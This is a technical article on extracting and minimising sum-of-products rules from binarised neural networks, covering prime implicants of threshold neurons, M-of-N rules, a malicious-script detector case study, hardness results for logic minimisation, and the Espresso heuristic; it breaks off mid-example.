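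The published error counts put bounds on how often the network and the rules agree on the test files. The network let 2 attacks through and blocked 25 benign files, while the rules let 6 attacks through and blocked 18 benign files. The two disagree on a file exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so they disagree on 11 files if their errors overlap as much as possible and on 51 if the errors don't overlap at all. They therefore agree on between 99.79% and 99.95% of the test files.

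Even if all 24,096 test files had different features, they would make up fewer than two in every million of the network's 2^34 possible inputs. Each row of the table stands for 262,144 inputs, one for each setting of the eighteen features left out, and the rules classify them all the same way. The rules can match the network on every input only if those eighteen features never change its output. A vote of 513 to 511 sets a row's output just as a unanimous vote does, even though the network gives different outputs for inputs in that row.

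Mereani and Howe (2021) examined how close the votes were, using 32 training cases per row. For the neural network, a fair number of rows had close votes, but almost all the test files fell on rows where the vote was clear. They conclude that the rows with close votes come from combinations that don't occur in practice.

That explains why the rules do so well on the test set, and for many applications it would be reassuring. It is less reassuring in security, because attackers choose their own inputs. An attacker might naturally try an unusual combination of characters, and those are the inputs on which the sampled rules predict the network's output least reliably. The exact rules from the 16-feature network don't have this weakness.

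### Looking up a decision and understanding the rules

Mereani and Howe (2019) call their rules auditable because one can look up the reason for any individual decision. They distinguish this from whether a person can understand the rule set as a whole. Each rule is easy to interpret by itself, but they leave open whether thousands of them together are intelligible.

Looking up a decision works well only for files that the list passes as benign because, as in the loan example, the rules explain only one verdict. When the list blocks a file, a reader learns only that none of the 2,560 products matched. Mereani and Howe give no separate list for the malicious rows.

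A computer doesn't need minimised rules, because it can store all 65,536 rows of the truth table, look up the right one immediately, and scan them to answer an auditor's questions about the classifier. Minimisation mainly helps a human reader see which features a decision depended on. If most rules name twelve or thirteen of the sixteen features, the reader learns only that three or four features made no difference.

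In 2021 Mereani and Howe reached a firmer conclusion. They still thought it unclear whether a person could interpret each decision in the context of so many rules. But they described the rules as a flattened decision tree over sixteen features, a series of yes-or-no questions, and concluded that it should count as an explainable classifier. They also thought a smaller data structure was unlikely to do the job. Neither paper tested the rules on people, so the change is one of interpretation.

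The 2021 paper's own results give reason to doubt the claim about smaller structures. The paper applies the same exhaustive method to two other kinds of classifier with the same sixteen features. One is a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a file with the k most similar files in the training set, here four. The other is a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold.

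| Classifier with 16 features | Test accuracy | Benign rows | Rules after minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99.83% | 18,292 | 1,598 |
| Neural network | 99.78% | 23,987 | 2,560 |
| Linear support vector machine | 99.90% | 31,947 | 8,043 |

All three are about equally accurate, yet the longest list is five times as long as the shortest. The length of a list evidently depends little on how hard the task is or how complicated the classifier is inside. On Boolean features, a linear support vector machine computes a single threshold function, as one neuron does. Sixteen weights and a threshold describe it completely, but writing it as a sum of products takes 8,043 rules.

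## Why a single binarised neuron can need millions of products

Minimisation can do little to shorten the rules of a threshold function, whether it is a linear support vector machine or a single neuron, because the covering stage of Quine-McCluskey cannot remove any of the prime implicants. A neuron with weights of +1 and −1 is easy to describe in words, but its list of rules can be as long as any threshold function's.

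### Every prime implicant of a neuron is essential

A threshold function is easier to analyse when all its weights are positive. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, get rid of a negative weight by replacing its variable with the variable's negation. Their example is a neuron that is true when

3x1 − 5x2 + 6x3 ≥ 5.

Since x2 equals 1 minus "not x2", the term −5x2 equals −5 plus 5 times "not x2". Moving the constant to the other side and sorting the weights gives

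6x3 + 5(not x2) + 3x1 ≥ 10.

The favourable literals are x3, "not x2" and x1. Making one of them true raises the sum, so it can change the output from false to true but never from true to false.

A prime implicant contains only favourable literals. Suppose a product guarantees a true output and includes the unfavourable literal "not x1". Take any input that satisfies the rest of the product. If x1 is off, the whole product is true, and so is the output. Switching x1 on adds 3 to the sum, so the output stays true. The rest of the product therefore guarantees a true output on its own, so the original product was not prime. A function that needs each variable in only one form, plain or negated, is unate, and *On the Complexity of Hazard-Free Formulas* (2024) proves the same result for all unate functions.

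Each prime implicant also has a row of the truth table that no other prime implicant covers. In this row, the prime implicant's literals are on and all the other favourable literals are off. Any other prime implicant that was true on this row would have to consist of some, but not all, of the first one's literals. But a prime implicant stops guaranteeing a true output if any literal is removed, so no other prime implicant covers the row. An example in *Combinatorial and Algorithmic Properties of One Matrix Structure at Monotone Boolean Functions* (2019) is the function "y or (x and z)". With the inputs in the order x, y, z, only "y" covers row 010 and only "x and z" covers row 101.

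Every prime implicant of a threshold function is therefore essential, so a minimal SoP must include all of them. Quine proved that a minimal SoP contains only prime implicants, which means the function has exactly one minimal SoP, the full list of its prime implicants. The covering chart reduced the not-all-equal network's six prime implicants to three, but it never removes any for a single neuron.

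This uniqueness helps an auditor, because two teams that correctly minimise the same neuron will get the same list and so can't give different reasons for the same decision. Even a heuristic program will find the minimum if it removes every superfluous literal and product, because only one such list exists. So the 8,043 rules for the support vector machine are probably the true minimum, even if the program that found them used Espresso.

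### Counting the products

In a k-of-n neuron, any k of the n literals guarantee a true output. With one literal removed, the other k − 1 might be the only ones on, and the output would be false. A product with more than k literals has some to spare. The prime implicants are therefore all the ways of choosing k literals from n, and their number is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!).

| Neuron | True rows | Products in the minimal SoP |
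|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5-of-9 | 256 | 126 |
| 13-of-25 | 16,777,216 | 5,200,300 |
| 51-of-101 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 2 × 10^29 |

The loan-screening neuron is the 2-of-3 case. Reading the list for the 13-of-25 neuron at one rule per second would take sixty days without a break, and each rule has thirteen conditions. Even this minimised list is about a third as long as the canonical form. Adding two inputs, to give a 14-of-27 neuron, makes the minimised list almost four times longer.

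Every SoP that matches the 13-of-25 neuron exactly has at least 5,200,300 products, so a faster computer or a better minimiser could not produce a shorter one. This limit applies only to sums of products, and a decision diagram can represent the same neuron with fewer than 200 nodes.

Listing the rules for "no" doesn't help either. The 13-of-25 neuron is false when at least 13 of its literals are off, which also takes 5,200,300 products. The two lists are equally long for every neuron in the table, because each is a majority vote over an odd number of literals. They differ in length when the threshold is away from the middle. A 2-of-25 neuron, for example, has 300 rules for "yes" and 25 for "no".

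### Why equal weights give the worst case

A threshold function of n inputs has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) prime implicants, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. Soegeng and colleagues state this bound, citing work by Muroga from 1971, and derive it from Sperner's theorem. The theorem applies because each prime implicant is a set of favourable literals and no such set contains another.

The bound can be proved by starting with all n favourable literals off and switching them on one at a time in a random order. For a prime implicant with s literals, the chance that its literals are the first s to come on is 1/C(n, s). This can't happen for two prime implicants in the same order, because the one completed later would contain the other. The chances for all the prime implicants therefore add up to at most 1. Each chance is at least 1/C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), because C(n, s) is largest when s = ⌊n/2⌋, so there are at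 most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) prime implicants.

A k-of-n neuron reaches this bound when k is half of n, rounded up or down. The 13-of-25 neuron therefore needs the maximum number of products for a threshold function of 25 inputs. Functions with unequal weights often need fewer. The support vector machine, with sixteen inputs, needed 62% of its bound of 12,870. The trained six-input nodes in Soegeng and colleagues' experiments averaged fewer than six products each, against a bound of 20.

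Binarising the weights makes a neuron easier to describe but its SoP harder to shorten. For example, "at least 13 of these 25 literals are true" can describe a neuron completely. When weights differ, a few heavy inputs may be enough to reach the threshold, which gives short products that make many longer ones unnecessary. With equal weights, every product needs k literals, and the SoP must list every combination of k inputs.

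The number of products also depends on the threshold. A 20-of-25 neuron needs 53,130 products, while a 23-of-25 neuron needs only 300. Batch normalisation probably keeps many thresholds near the middle, though. When the constant it adds after rescaling is small, the threshold on the weighted sum is close to the neuron's average sum. If inputs also agree with their weights about half the time, k is close to n/2. In the smallest of Umuroglu and colleagues' networks, which has 128 neurons per layer, a neuron in the second hidden layer could need about 2.4 × 10^37 products.

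### Rules that count

Researchers in rule extraction faced this problem well before binarised networks, and one solution was to allow rules that require a given number of conditions to be true. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) began with the standard search for sets of connections whose weights exceed a neuron's bias. For one neuron, this search produced four rules with three conditions each. They noticed that a single rule could replace all four: "if 3 of B, C, D and not E are true, then A".

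They called this an M-of-N rule, which is another name for a k-of-n function. It includes the ordinary connectives as special cases, since it is an AND when M equals N and an OR when M is 1. Their extraction method has six steps:

1. Group each neuron's incoming weights into clusters of similar size.
2. Replace every weight in a cluster with the cluster's average.
3. Delete clusters that can't affect the neuron's output, or that never matter for classifying a training example.
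4. Retrain the biases while keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write each neuron as a rule with a weighted sum and a threshold.
6. Replace the weighted sum with M-of-N rules, unless this takes more than five of them.

One of their examples has seven inputs, four with weights of about 1.1 and three with weights of about 6.1. The four light inputs can never decide the outcome, so the method deletes them and the neuron becomes "2 of 3". Another example has two clusters left at the fifth step. The neuron is true when

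5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10.

Three rules replace the sum: two from the first group, or one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. These would become 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules if written as ordinary products.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology, using networks they had built from experts' rules and then trained. One problem was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The standard search produced 322 rules for this task, while the M-of-N method reduced a network of about 3,000 connections to nine rules. Five of the nine still contain decimal weights, and Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky".

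The M-of-N rules agreed with the promoter network on 99% of the training examples. On the other problem, finding the boundaries of the segments that cells cut out of a gene's transcript, they agreed on 93%. Agreement was much lower where the networks were wrong, at 10% for promoters and 31% for boundaries. This is a serious flaw for an auditor who wants to find a network's mistakes, although correcting them is welcome in a classifier.

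The disagreements arise because averaging weights and deleting inputs can change what a neuron computes. A neuron with weights of +1 and −1 needs neither step because its weights already have the same size, so its M-of-N rule follows exactly from the arithmetic. People may still find a rule such as "at least 13 of these 25" hard to apply.

Two M-of-N conditions together can express functions that no single neuron can compute. In one of Towell and Shavlik's artificial problems, the answer is yes when exactly two of six facts are true. Any two rows of the truth table where the answer is yes differ in at least two positions, so none can be merged and the minimal SoP has fifteen products of six literals each. Two M-of-N conditions express the same function in one line, as "at least 2, and not at least 3".

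### Limiting the length of products

In *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks* (1997), Tsukimoto used only ordinary products but avoided an exponential search. The method tests short products before long ones and can stop at a length chosen in advance. In *Method, apparatus and storage medium configured to analyze predictive accuracy* (2002), a patent assigned to Toshiba, Tsukimoto recommends a limit low enough for people to understand the result.

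The patent includes an example that amounts to a neuron that is true when

0.6x1 + 0.2x2 + 0.2x3 + 0.2x4 + 0.05x5 ≥ 0.5.

The input x1 reaches the threshold of 0.5 alone, so it becomes a rule, and the method skips every longer product that contains it. No pair of the remaining inputs reaches the threshold. The only triple that does is x2, x3 and x4, with a total of 0.6. The result is "x1 or (x2 and x3 and x4)", which matches the neuron exactly.

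Limiting products to two literals would have lost the second rule. For a k-of-n neuron, any limit below k loses every rule. For example, a 13-of-25 neuron has 2,625 products of up to three favourable literals. A computer can test them almost instantly, but none guarantees a true output. The extracted list is therefore empty, which is equivalent to always answering "no", although the neuron is true on half of all inputs.

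Limiting the length of each rule doesn't guarantee a short list either. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

### Finding the short form when there is one

Liu and colleagues wanted an exact method that needs no preset limit. Their algorithm makes all the weights positive, sorts them from largest to smallest, and then checks whether the neuron has one of two short forms.

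The first form is a nested function, in which the inputs can be tested one after another. At each step, the algorithm looks at the largest remaining weight:

- If this weight reaches the threshold without help, its literal is sufficient. The algorithm writes "x or ..." and continues with the other inputs and the same threshold.
- If the other weights together can't reach the threshold, the literal is necessary. The algorithm writes "x and ...", subtracts the weight from the threshold and continues.
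- If neither is true, the neuron is not nested.

Take a neuron with weights 5, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and threshold 10, which is Liu and colleagues' example multiplied by ten. Without x1 the other weights add up to only 8, so x1 is necessary and the threshold falls to 5. Without x2 the rest add up to 4, so x2 is necessary too and the threshold falls to 1. Each remaining input can reach 1 alone. The result is

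x1 and x2 and (x3 or x4 or x5 or x6).

Tsukimoto's method gives four products for the same neuron, one for each input in the brackets, with twelve literals instead of six.

The other short form is a k-of-n function. For each k from 2 upwards, the algorithm checks whether the k smallest weights together reach the threshold and the k − 1 largest do not. If both are true, any k inputs are enough and no k − 1 inputs are. With weights 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4 and threshold 8, the two smallest add up to 8 and the largest is 5, so the neuron is "at least 2 of 5". Tsukimoto's method gives ten products for the same neuron.

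If the neuron has neither form, the algorithm splits it on the input with the largest weight. One part fixes this input to on and lowers the threshold by its weight, while the other omits the input and keeps the full threshold. The algorithm then applies the same tests to each part and splits again where necessary.

Both tests are fast, and a neuron with weights of +1 and −1 always passes one of them. Threshold functions with arbitrary weights rarely pass either. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound of 2^(n(n−1)/2) on the number of threshold functions of n inputs, and show that at most n! × 5^n are nested, so with 25 inputs fewer than one in 10^47 is nested. However, trained neurons are not a random sample of threshold functions, and biologists have reported that many functions in gene regulation are nested.

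### Where the algorithm fails to find a short rule

An irrelevant input can make a simple rule hard to see. Liu and colleagues give a neuron with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and threshold 29. Any three of the first six weights add up to at least 30, while any two add up to at most 23, or 24 with the last weight. The neuron therefore fires exactly when at least three of the first six inputs are on, and the seventh input never matters.

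The algorithm misses this because it tests for a k-of-n function over all seven inputs. The test fails for k = 3 because the three smallest weights add up to only 21, and for k = 4 because the three largest add up to 34, which is over the threshold. The neuron isn't nested either, so the algorithm keeps splitting and produces a formula with 34 literals. That is shorter than the minimal SoP, which has twenty products and sixty literals, but it hides the counting rule.

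Liu and colleagues suggest also splitting on the smallest weight and keeping the shorter of the two results, though this can take much longer. Towell and Shavlik's third step would handle this neuron more directly by deleting the seventh input.

Other functions produce long formulas even though they have no irrelevant inputs. *Property-Directed Reachability as Abstract Interpretation in the Monotone Theory* (2021) proves that testing whether one binary number is larger than another takes exponentially many prime implicants. The test is a threshold function whose weights double from one bit to the next. A first-layer neuron that reads pixels bit by bit could use it to compare the brightness of two pixels. For two 8-bit values, the minimal SoP has 255 products, and each extra bit roughly doubles that number. Liu and colleagues' splitting also produces exponentially long formulas, because it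 writes out the comparison of the remaining bits twice for each leading bit.

In the worst case, their algorithm takes exponential time and produces a formula of exponential size. They consider very large output unavoidable for some neurons if the rules must be exact Boolean functions.

An alternative to listing the products is to calculate how often the neuron is true. If the inputs are independent, this can be done one input at a time, using a table of the probability that the remaining inputs contribute at least a given amount. For a 13-of-25 neuron, the table needs only about 325 entries. When each input is on half the time, a 5-of-10 neuron is true for 62.3% of input combinations, and for 74.6% of those where x1 is on. An auditor can use these exact figures to see how much x1 matters, but not to identify which combinations make the neuron true.

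For networks with hidden layers, Liu and colleagues substitute each neuron's formula into the formulas of the next layer, and they warn that the result may be very complicated. In their experiments they therefore allowed at most three literals per product. They also left out the k-of-n test for simplicity, so the experiments don't show how well counting rules work in whole networks.

The capped rules were short and accurate. On data about 5,644 mushrooms, the extracted rule classed a mushroom as edible if its spore print was not green and it either had no odour or smelled of almond or anise, which was right for 99.7% of them. But when one of the networks was trained much longer, until its training error was close to zero, the extracted rule grew to more than twenty literals, even with the cap.

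## Why growth and hardness defeat minimisation for whole networks

A single binarised neuron can need millions of products, and a network can need far more. Minimisation can fail for four different reasons, which people often lump together as exponential growth. The truth table can have too many rows to fill in. The function can have many more prime implicants than rows. The minimal SoP can itself be too long to read or even to store. Even when a short SoP exists, finding it can take too long. Solving one of these problems often doesn't help with the others. For example, a faster computer can fill in a larger table, but it can't shorten a minimal SoP.

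### The table doubles with every input

A network with n inputs has a truth table of 2^n rows. The times below assume a computer that runs the network on 100 million rows per second.

| Inputs | Rows | Time to fill in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 microseconds |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.7 milliseconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 seconds |
| 34 | 17,179,869,184 | 3 minutes |
| 784 | about 10^236 | about 3 × 10^220 years |

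The last line is for a 28 × 28 image, such as an MNIST digit, with every pixel either black or white. With eight bits of brightness per pixel, the same image has 6,272 binary inputs and the truth table has about 10^1888 rows.

The practical limit is much closer to 34 inputs than to 784. At the same speed, a table for 50 inputs takes 130 days and one for 60 inputs takes 365 years. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more inputs in the same time. Hidden neurons make each row slower to compute but add no rows, so a deep network with 16 inputs is much easier to tabulate than a single neuron with 60.

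We can skip the truth table by writing the network as an SoP layer by layer and applying Quine's 1955 method, but that method still has to generate every prime implicant.

### Prime implicants can outnumber the rows

Each input can appear in a product plain, negated or not at all, so n inputs allow 3^n different products. Chandra and Markowsky (1978), in *On the Number of Prime Implicants*, proved that the maximum number of prime implicants a function of n inputs can have is at least on the order of 3^n/n and at most on the order of 3^n/√n. Chukhrov, in *Properties of Boolean functions with the extremal number of prime implicants*, puts the remaining gap between the two bounds at a factor of about √n.

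*On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (2014) describes the function behind the lower bound. It is the OR of all products in which a third of the variables appear plain, a third appear negated and a third are absent, so it is true when at least a third of the inputs are on and at least a third are off. The smallest case is the not-all-equal network, which has three inputs and six prime implicants.

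Larger cases need no more neurons than that network. For example, a network with ten inputs can compute "at least three on and at least three off" as follows. One hidden neuron tests whether the sum of the inputs is at least 3, the other tests whether it is at least 8, and the output neuron fires when the first is on and the second is off. Every product with three plain and three negated literals is a prime implicant, and there are 10!/(3! × 3! × 4!) = 4,200 of them. Dropping a plain literal, for instance, leaves a product that is true on a row with only two inputs on, where the network outputs 0.

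| Inputs | Condition for "yes" | Rows in the table | Prime implicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 3 on and 3 off | 1,024 | 4,200 |
| 16 | at least 5 on and 5 off | 65,536 | 2,018,016 |
| 20 | at least 7 on and 7 off | 1,048,576 | 133,024,320 |

With 20 inputs, a computer fills in the truth table in a hundredth of a second. The merging stage of Quine-McCluskey then has to handle about 653 million products, including the minterms and intermediate products. The covering chart has 133 million rows, one for each prime implicant, and 8.5 billion crosses. Nearly all of this work is wasted. No function of 20 inputs needs more than 524,288 products, so the minimal SoP uses fewer than 0.4% of the prime implicants.

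A function can have a huge number of prime implicants even if its minimal SoP is short. Take forty inputs, x1 to x20 and y1 to y20, and the SoP

(x1 and x2 and ... and x20) or (not x1 and y1) or (not x2 and y2) or ... or (not x20 and y20).

This SoP has 21 products, and no SoP for the function has fewer. But replacing any x in the long product with its partner y still guarantees a true output. Suppose y3 replaces x3. If x3 is on, the original long product is true. If x3 is off, "not x3 and y3" is true. Each of the twenty positions allows this choice, so the long product has 2^20 versions, all of them prime. With the twenty short products, this makes 1,048,596 prime implicants. Chandra and Markowsky proved that a function with an SoP of k products has at most 2^k prime implicants, which for 21 products is about 2.1 million, so this example reaches half the limit. Someone who applied Quine's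 1955 method to these 21 products would have to generate over a million products before getting the same 21 back.

Limiting each hidden neuron to a few inputs doesn't prevent the growth either. *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* splits the variables into small blocks, puts a copy of Chandra and Markowsky's function on each block and joins the copies with AND. Each prime implicant of the combined function consists of one prime implicant from each block, so the numbers multiply. With thirty inputs in ten blocks of three, the function is true when no block has all its inputs equal. Twenty hidden neurons, two per block, can compute it with three inputs each. Each block has six prime implicants, so the whole function has 6^10, or about 60 million.

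The minimal SoP for these ten blocks is much shorter than the full list of prime implicants, but it still has 3^10 = 59,049 products because each block needs three. *On converting CNF to DNF* studies the general question of how long the shortest SoP can be for a function that can be written as a short AND of ORs.

### A small network that needs the longest possible list

Parity is the function that is true when an odd number of inputs are on. A binarised network with n inputs can compute it with n hidden neurons. The k-th hidden neuron, h_k, outputs 1 when the sum of the inputs is at least k, and the output neuron fires when

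h1 − h2 + h3 − h4 + ... ≥ 1.

If exactly s inputs are on, then h1 to h_s are 1 and the rest are 0. The total is therefore 1 − 1 + 1 − ..., with s terms, which is 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even. For example, with three of five inputs on, it is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. All the weights are +1 or −1.

Changing any one input of a parity function changes the output, so no two true rows are neighbours and no minterms merge. Quine-McCluskey stops after its first round of comparisons. Half the rows are true, and each needs its own product of all n literals.

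| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Weights | Products in the minimal SoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 512 |
| 16 | 16 | 272 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 20 | 420 | 524,288 |
| 34 | 34 | 1,190 | 8,589,934,592 |

The list for "no" is just as long, because half of the rows are false and no two of them are neighbours either. With 20 inputs, a network with 420 weights needs a list of more than ten million literals.

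No function needs a longer list than parity. Wolfram Science's *[Boolean] formula sizes* gives the maximum for n inputs as 2^(n−1) products. This many always suffice because the rows of the truth table form 2^(n−1) pairs that differ only in the first input, and each pair needs at most one product. If both rows in a pair are true, they merge into one product, and if only one is true, its minterm is enough. A binarised network with one small hidden layer can therefore need as many products as any function of n inputs.

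The difficulty comes entirely from the sum-of-products form, since "an odd number of inputs are on" describes the parity network completely. Few real tasks resemble parity, which weakens the example as a case against minimisation. It would be very strange, for instance, if changing any single fact in a loan application always reversed the decision.

### How long the list is for most functions

For small n, one can count how many functions need each number of products. According to Wolfram Science, 26 of the 65,536 functions of four inputs need the maximum of eight products. The most common number is four, which 28,904 functions need, and the average is 4.1. With three inputs, the maximum is four and the average is 2.3. In both cases, the average is a little over half the maximum.

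For larger n, counting gives a lower limit on the number of products needed. There are 3^n possible products, so there are at most 3^(nm) ways to choose m of them, while there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs. With 20 inputs and 33,000 products, SoPs can express fewer than one function in 10^750, so almost every function of 20 inputs needs more than 33,000 products. In general, almost every function needs at least about 2^n/(1.6n) products, so the length of a typical list nearly doubles with each new input. The average number needed is also known to be at most of the order of 2^n/(log n × log log n), so as n grows, typical functions need a smaller fraction of the products that parity needs, but this fraction shrinks very slowly.

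These figures do not apply directly to trained networks. A network with 420 weights of +1 or −1 has 2^420 weight settings, so even allowing for its thresholds, it can compute only a tiny fraction of the 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions of 20 inputs. Training also favours functions that fit real-world data, which tends to have more structure than a random truth table.

Mereani and Howe's detector of malicious scripts supports this. Their 16-feature network needed 2,560 products, about 8% of the maximum. By the same counting argument, fewer than one in 10^185 functions of 16 inputs has an SoP that short. The network had learned an exceptionally simple function by this standard, but its list of rules was still far too long to read through. A random function of 16 inputs has tens of thousands of relevant rows, so a much simpler function can still need thousands of products.

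### Finding the shortest list in a complete table

Even when the table is complete and the minimal SoP is short, the minimiser still has to find that SoP. The difficulty depends on the kind of input it receives, and results for one kind don't automatically apply to another.

| Given | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The full truth table, with 2^n rows | Decide whether some SoP has at most k products | NP-complete |
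| The full truth table | Come within a factor proportional to n of the minimum | Fast |
| The full truth table | Come within a certain power of n | NP-hard |
| An SoP, not necessarily minimal | Decide whether an equivalent SoP has at most k products | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A network with one hidden layer | Decide whether it ever outputs 1 | NP-hard |

A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in time bounded by a power of the input's length. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a method that solves any of them that quickly in every case. For minimisation from a truth table, the input is the table, whose length is exponential in n, so a program that takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows would count as fast.

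By this measure, finding the prime implicants is easy, because there are at most 3^n of them, which is less than the square of the number of rows. The hard part is solving the covering chart. William Masek is credited with proving in 1979 that minimisation from a full table is NP-complete, but he never published the proof. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, by Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, gives a much simpler one.

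Their proof turns a known NP-complete problem into a truth table. Set cover asks for the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. In the version they use, the elements fall into three groups and every set contains one element from each group. The construction works like this:

1. Give each element in the collection its own binary code, with exactly half of the bits on.
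2. Divide each row of the truth table into three blocks of bits, one for each group. An element's row has its code in its own group's block and zeros everywhere else. These rows are true.
3. For each set, write the codes of its three members into the three blocks. Then form the product that requires an input to be off wherever this pattern has a zero.
4. Make every other row on which one of these products is true a don't-care, and make all remaining rows false.

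The product for a set is true on the rows of its three members and on no other element's row, because when two different codes have the same number of 1s, neither contains all the other's 1s. So choosing the fewest products is the same as choosing the fewest sets. The codes need only a few bits, which keeps the table small enough for the argument to work.

This table has don't-cares, but an older construction by James Gimpel removes them. It adds two inputs so that each former don't-care forces exactly one extra product into the SoP. The minimum rises by a known amount, and a fast method for finding it would also solve set cover quickly. Covering charts therefore remain hard to solve even when they are restricted to those that come from truth tables.

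### Settling for nearly the shortest list

The greedy method is a simple way to get a reasonably short list. It repeatedly picks the prime implicant that covers the most uncovered rows. On the three-input not-all-equal network, it might pick "a and not b" and then "b and not a", since each covers two new rows. No prime implicant covers both remaining rows, 001 and 110, so the final list has four products when three are enough.

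Feldman (2005), in *Hardness of Approximate Two-level Logic Minimization and PAC Learning with Membership Queries*, gives the guarantee that the greedy method's list is at most ln(2^n), or about 0.7n, times as long as the shortest one. For 20 inputs, that is about 14 times as long. This guarantee is close to the best possible for the greedy method, since Allender and colleagues construct functions on which its list is longer than the minimum by a factor proportional to n.

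Other fast methods can't do much better. Feldman proved that it is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^γ of the minimum, for some constant γ > 0. *Hardness of Minimizing and Learning DNF Expressions* (2008) raised the exponent to any value below 1, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Saket, in *Intractability results for problems in computational learning and approximation*, describes this factor as almost optimal, because the greedy method already achieves a factor proportional to n.

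These theorems apply as the number of inputs, n, grows without limit, but full truth tables are practical only up to around 40 inputs. Feldman's result doesn't specify γ. If it were 0.1, the factor for 20 inputs would be 1.35, and getting 27 rules instead of 20 would matter little to an auditor. The theorems explain why nobody has found a fast method with a much better guarantee, but they don't imply that minimisers do badly on tables of practical size.

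Very short lists are also an exception. Allender and colleagues note that a fast method can find the minimal SoP when it has no more than about √n products, where n is the number of inputs. They obtain hardness results for minimal SoPs whose length grows faster than n, while the case of about n products remains open. With 20 inputs, √n is between four and five. Many lists that a person could comfortably read are longer than that but shorter than n, so neither result covers them.

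### Starting from a formula or from the network

Beyond about 40 inputs, a minimiser has to start from something more compact than a truth table. If it starts from a formula, the problem is in a higher complexity class. Umans proved in 1998 that minimising an SoP, given another SoP for the same function, is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. That level contains questions of the form "is there a short SoP that agrees with this formula on every input?", whereas a question in NP has only the "is there" part. With a truth table, a program can check a candidate SoP on every input by going through the rows, but a formula has no such list, so checking even one candidate is hard.

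According to *The complexity of formula minimization*, versions of this problem inspired the definition of the hierarchy in the early 1970s, so the proof took about 25 years. In *The complexity of two-level logic minimization*, Villa (2006) also remarks that some central questions in the field had been settled only in the preceding few years. Approximation is also harder here. Feldman reports that Umans ruled out approximation to within a factor of some power of the given formula's length, unless the hierarchy is much simpler than most researchers believe. A formula's length can be exponential in its number of variables, so this factor can be far larger than a power of n.

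Every SoP can be written as a network with one hidden layer. For example, the product "x1 and x2 and not x3" becomes a hidden neuron that fires when x1 + x2 − x3 ≥ 2, and the output neuron computes the OR of all such neurons. Minimising a network's function is therefore at least as hard as minimising an SoP.

Even simpler properties of a network can be hard to determine. Liu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever outputs 1. They start from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause is an OR of at most three literals.

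The translation uses one hidden neuron per clause. A plain literal gets the weight +1, a negated literal gets −1, and variables outside the clause get 0, which means that they have no connection to the neuron. The threshold is 1 minus the number of negated literals. The clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" becomes

x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0,

which fails only when x1 and x3 are off and x2 is on, exactly as the clause does. The output neuron gives every hidden neuron a weight of 1, and its threshold is the number of clauses, so it fires only when all the clauses are true. The network outputs 1 on some input exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

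Exact rules are hard to extract from a network even if they need not be minimal. If a network never outputs 1, its minimal SoP has no products. A program that always extracted a correct SoP in time polynomial in the combined length of the network and the SoP could identify such networks, and so solve 3SAT in polynomial time. Extraction can therefore take a very long time even when the SoP is empty, not only when it is long.

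Liu and colleagues show that two hidden neurons are enough to make the question hard if the weights can be very large. One neuron tests whether a weighted sum is at least b, and the other tests whether it is at least b + 1. The output fires when only the first neuron does, so it fires when the sum is exactly b. Deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to exactly b is another standard NP-complete problem.

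With weights of +1 and −1, however, a network with two hidden neurons is easy to handle. Liu and colleagues calculate how often one neuron is true, and they extend this method to several neurons at once. For two neurons, it uses a table with one entry for each input variable and each pair of partial sums. With 784 input variables, the table has at most about 480 million entries, and the method gives the exact share of all 10^236 input combinations on which the network outputs 1. Each further hidden neuron can make the table several hundred times larger. The method is practical for very narrow networks, but it only counts the input combinations that give a 1 and doesn't produce rules for them.

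### How Espresso searches for a short list

Hardness results show that every fast method fails on some inputs, but not how common those inputs are. Engineers minimised circuits successfully for decades without knowing this. *The complexity of formula minimization* reports that heuristics routinely solve fairly large instances in logic synthesis, the automatic design of circuits. The best-known heuristic is Espresso, which researchers at IBM and Berkeley developed in the early 1980s.

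Espresso doesn't list all the prime implicants. It starts from one correct SoP, often just the minterms, and keeps changing it. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, describe its three main operations:

- Expand removes literals from a product for as long as the product stays false on every row that must be false.
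- Irredundant deletes products that the list can do without.
- Reduce adds literals back to a product, shrinking it as far as possible without leaving any true row uncovered.

Reduce seems to undo the work of Expand. Its purpose is to let the next round of Expand enlarge the products in a different direction. The not-all-equal network shows how this can help. Suppose Espresso has reached the four-product list

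(a and not b) or (b and not c) or (b and not a) or (c and not b).

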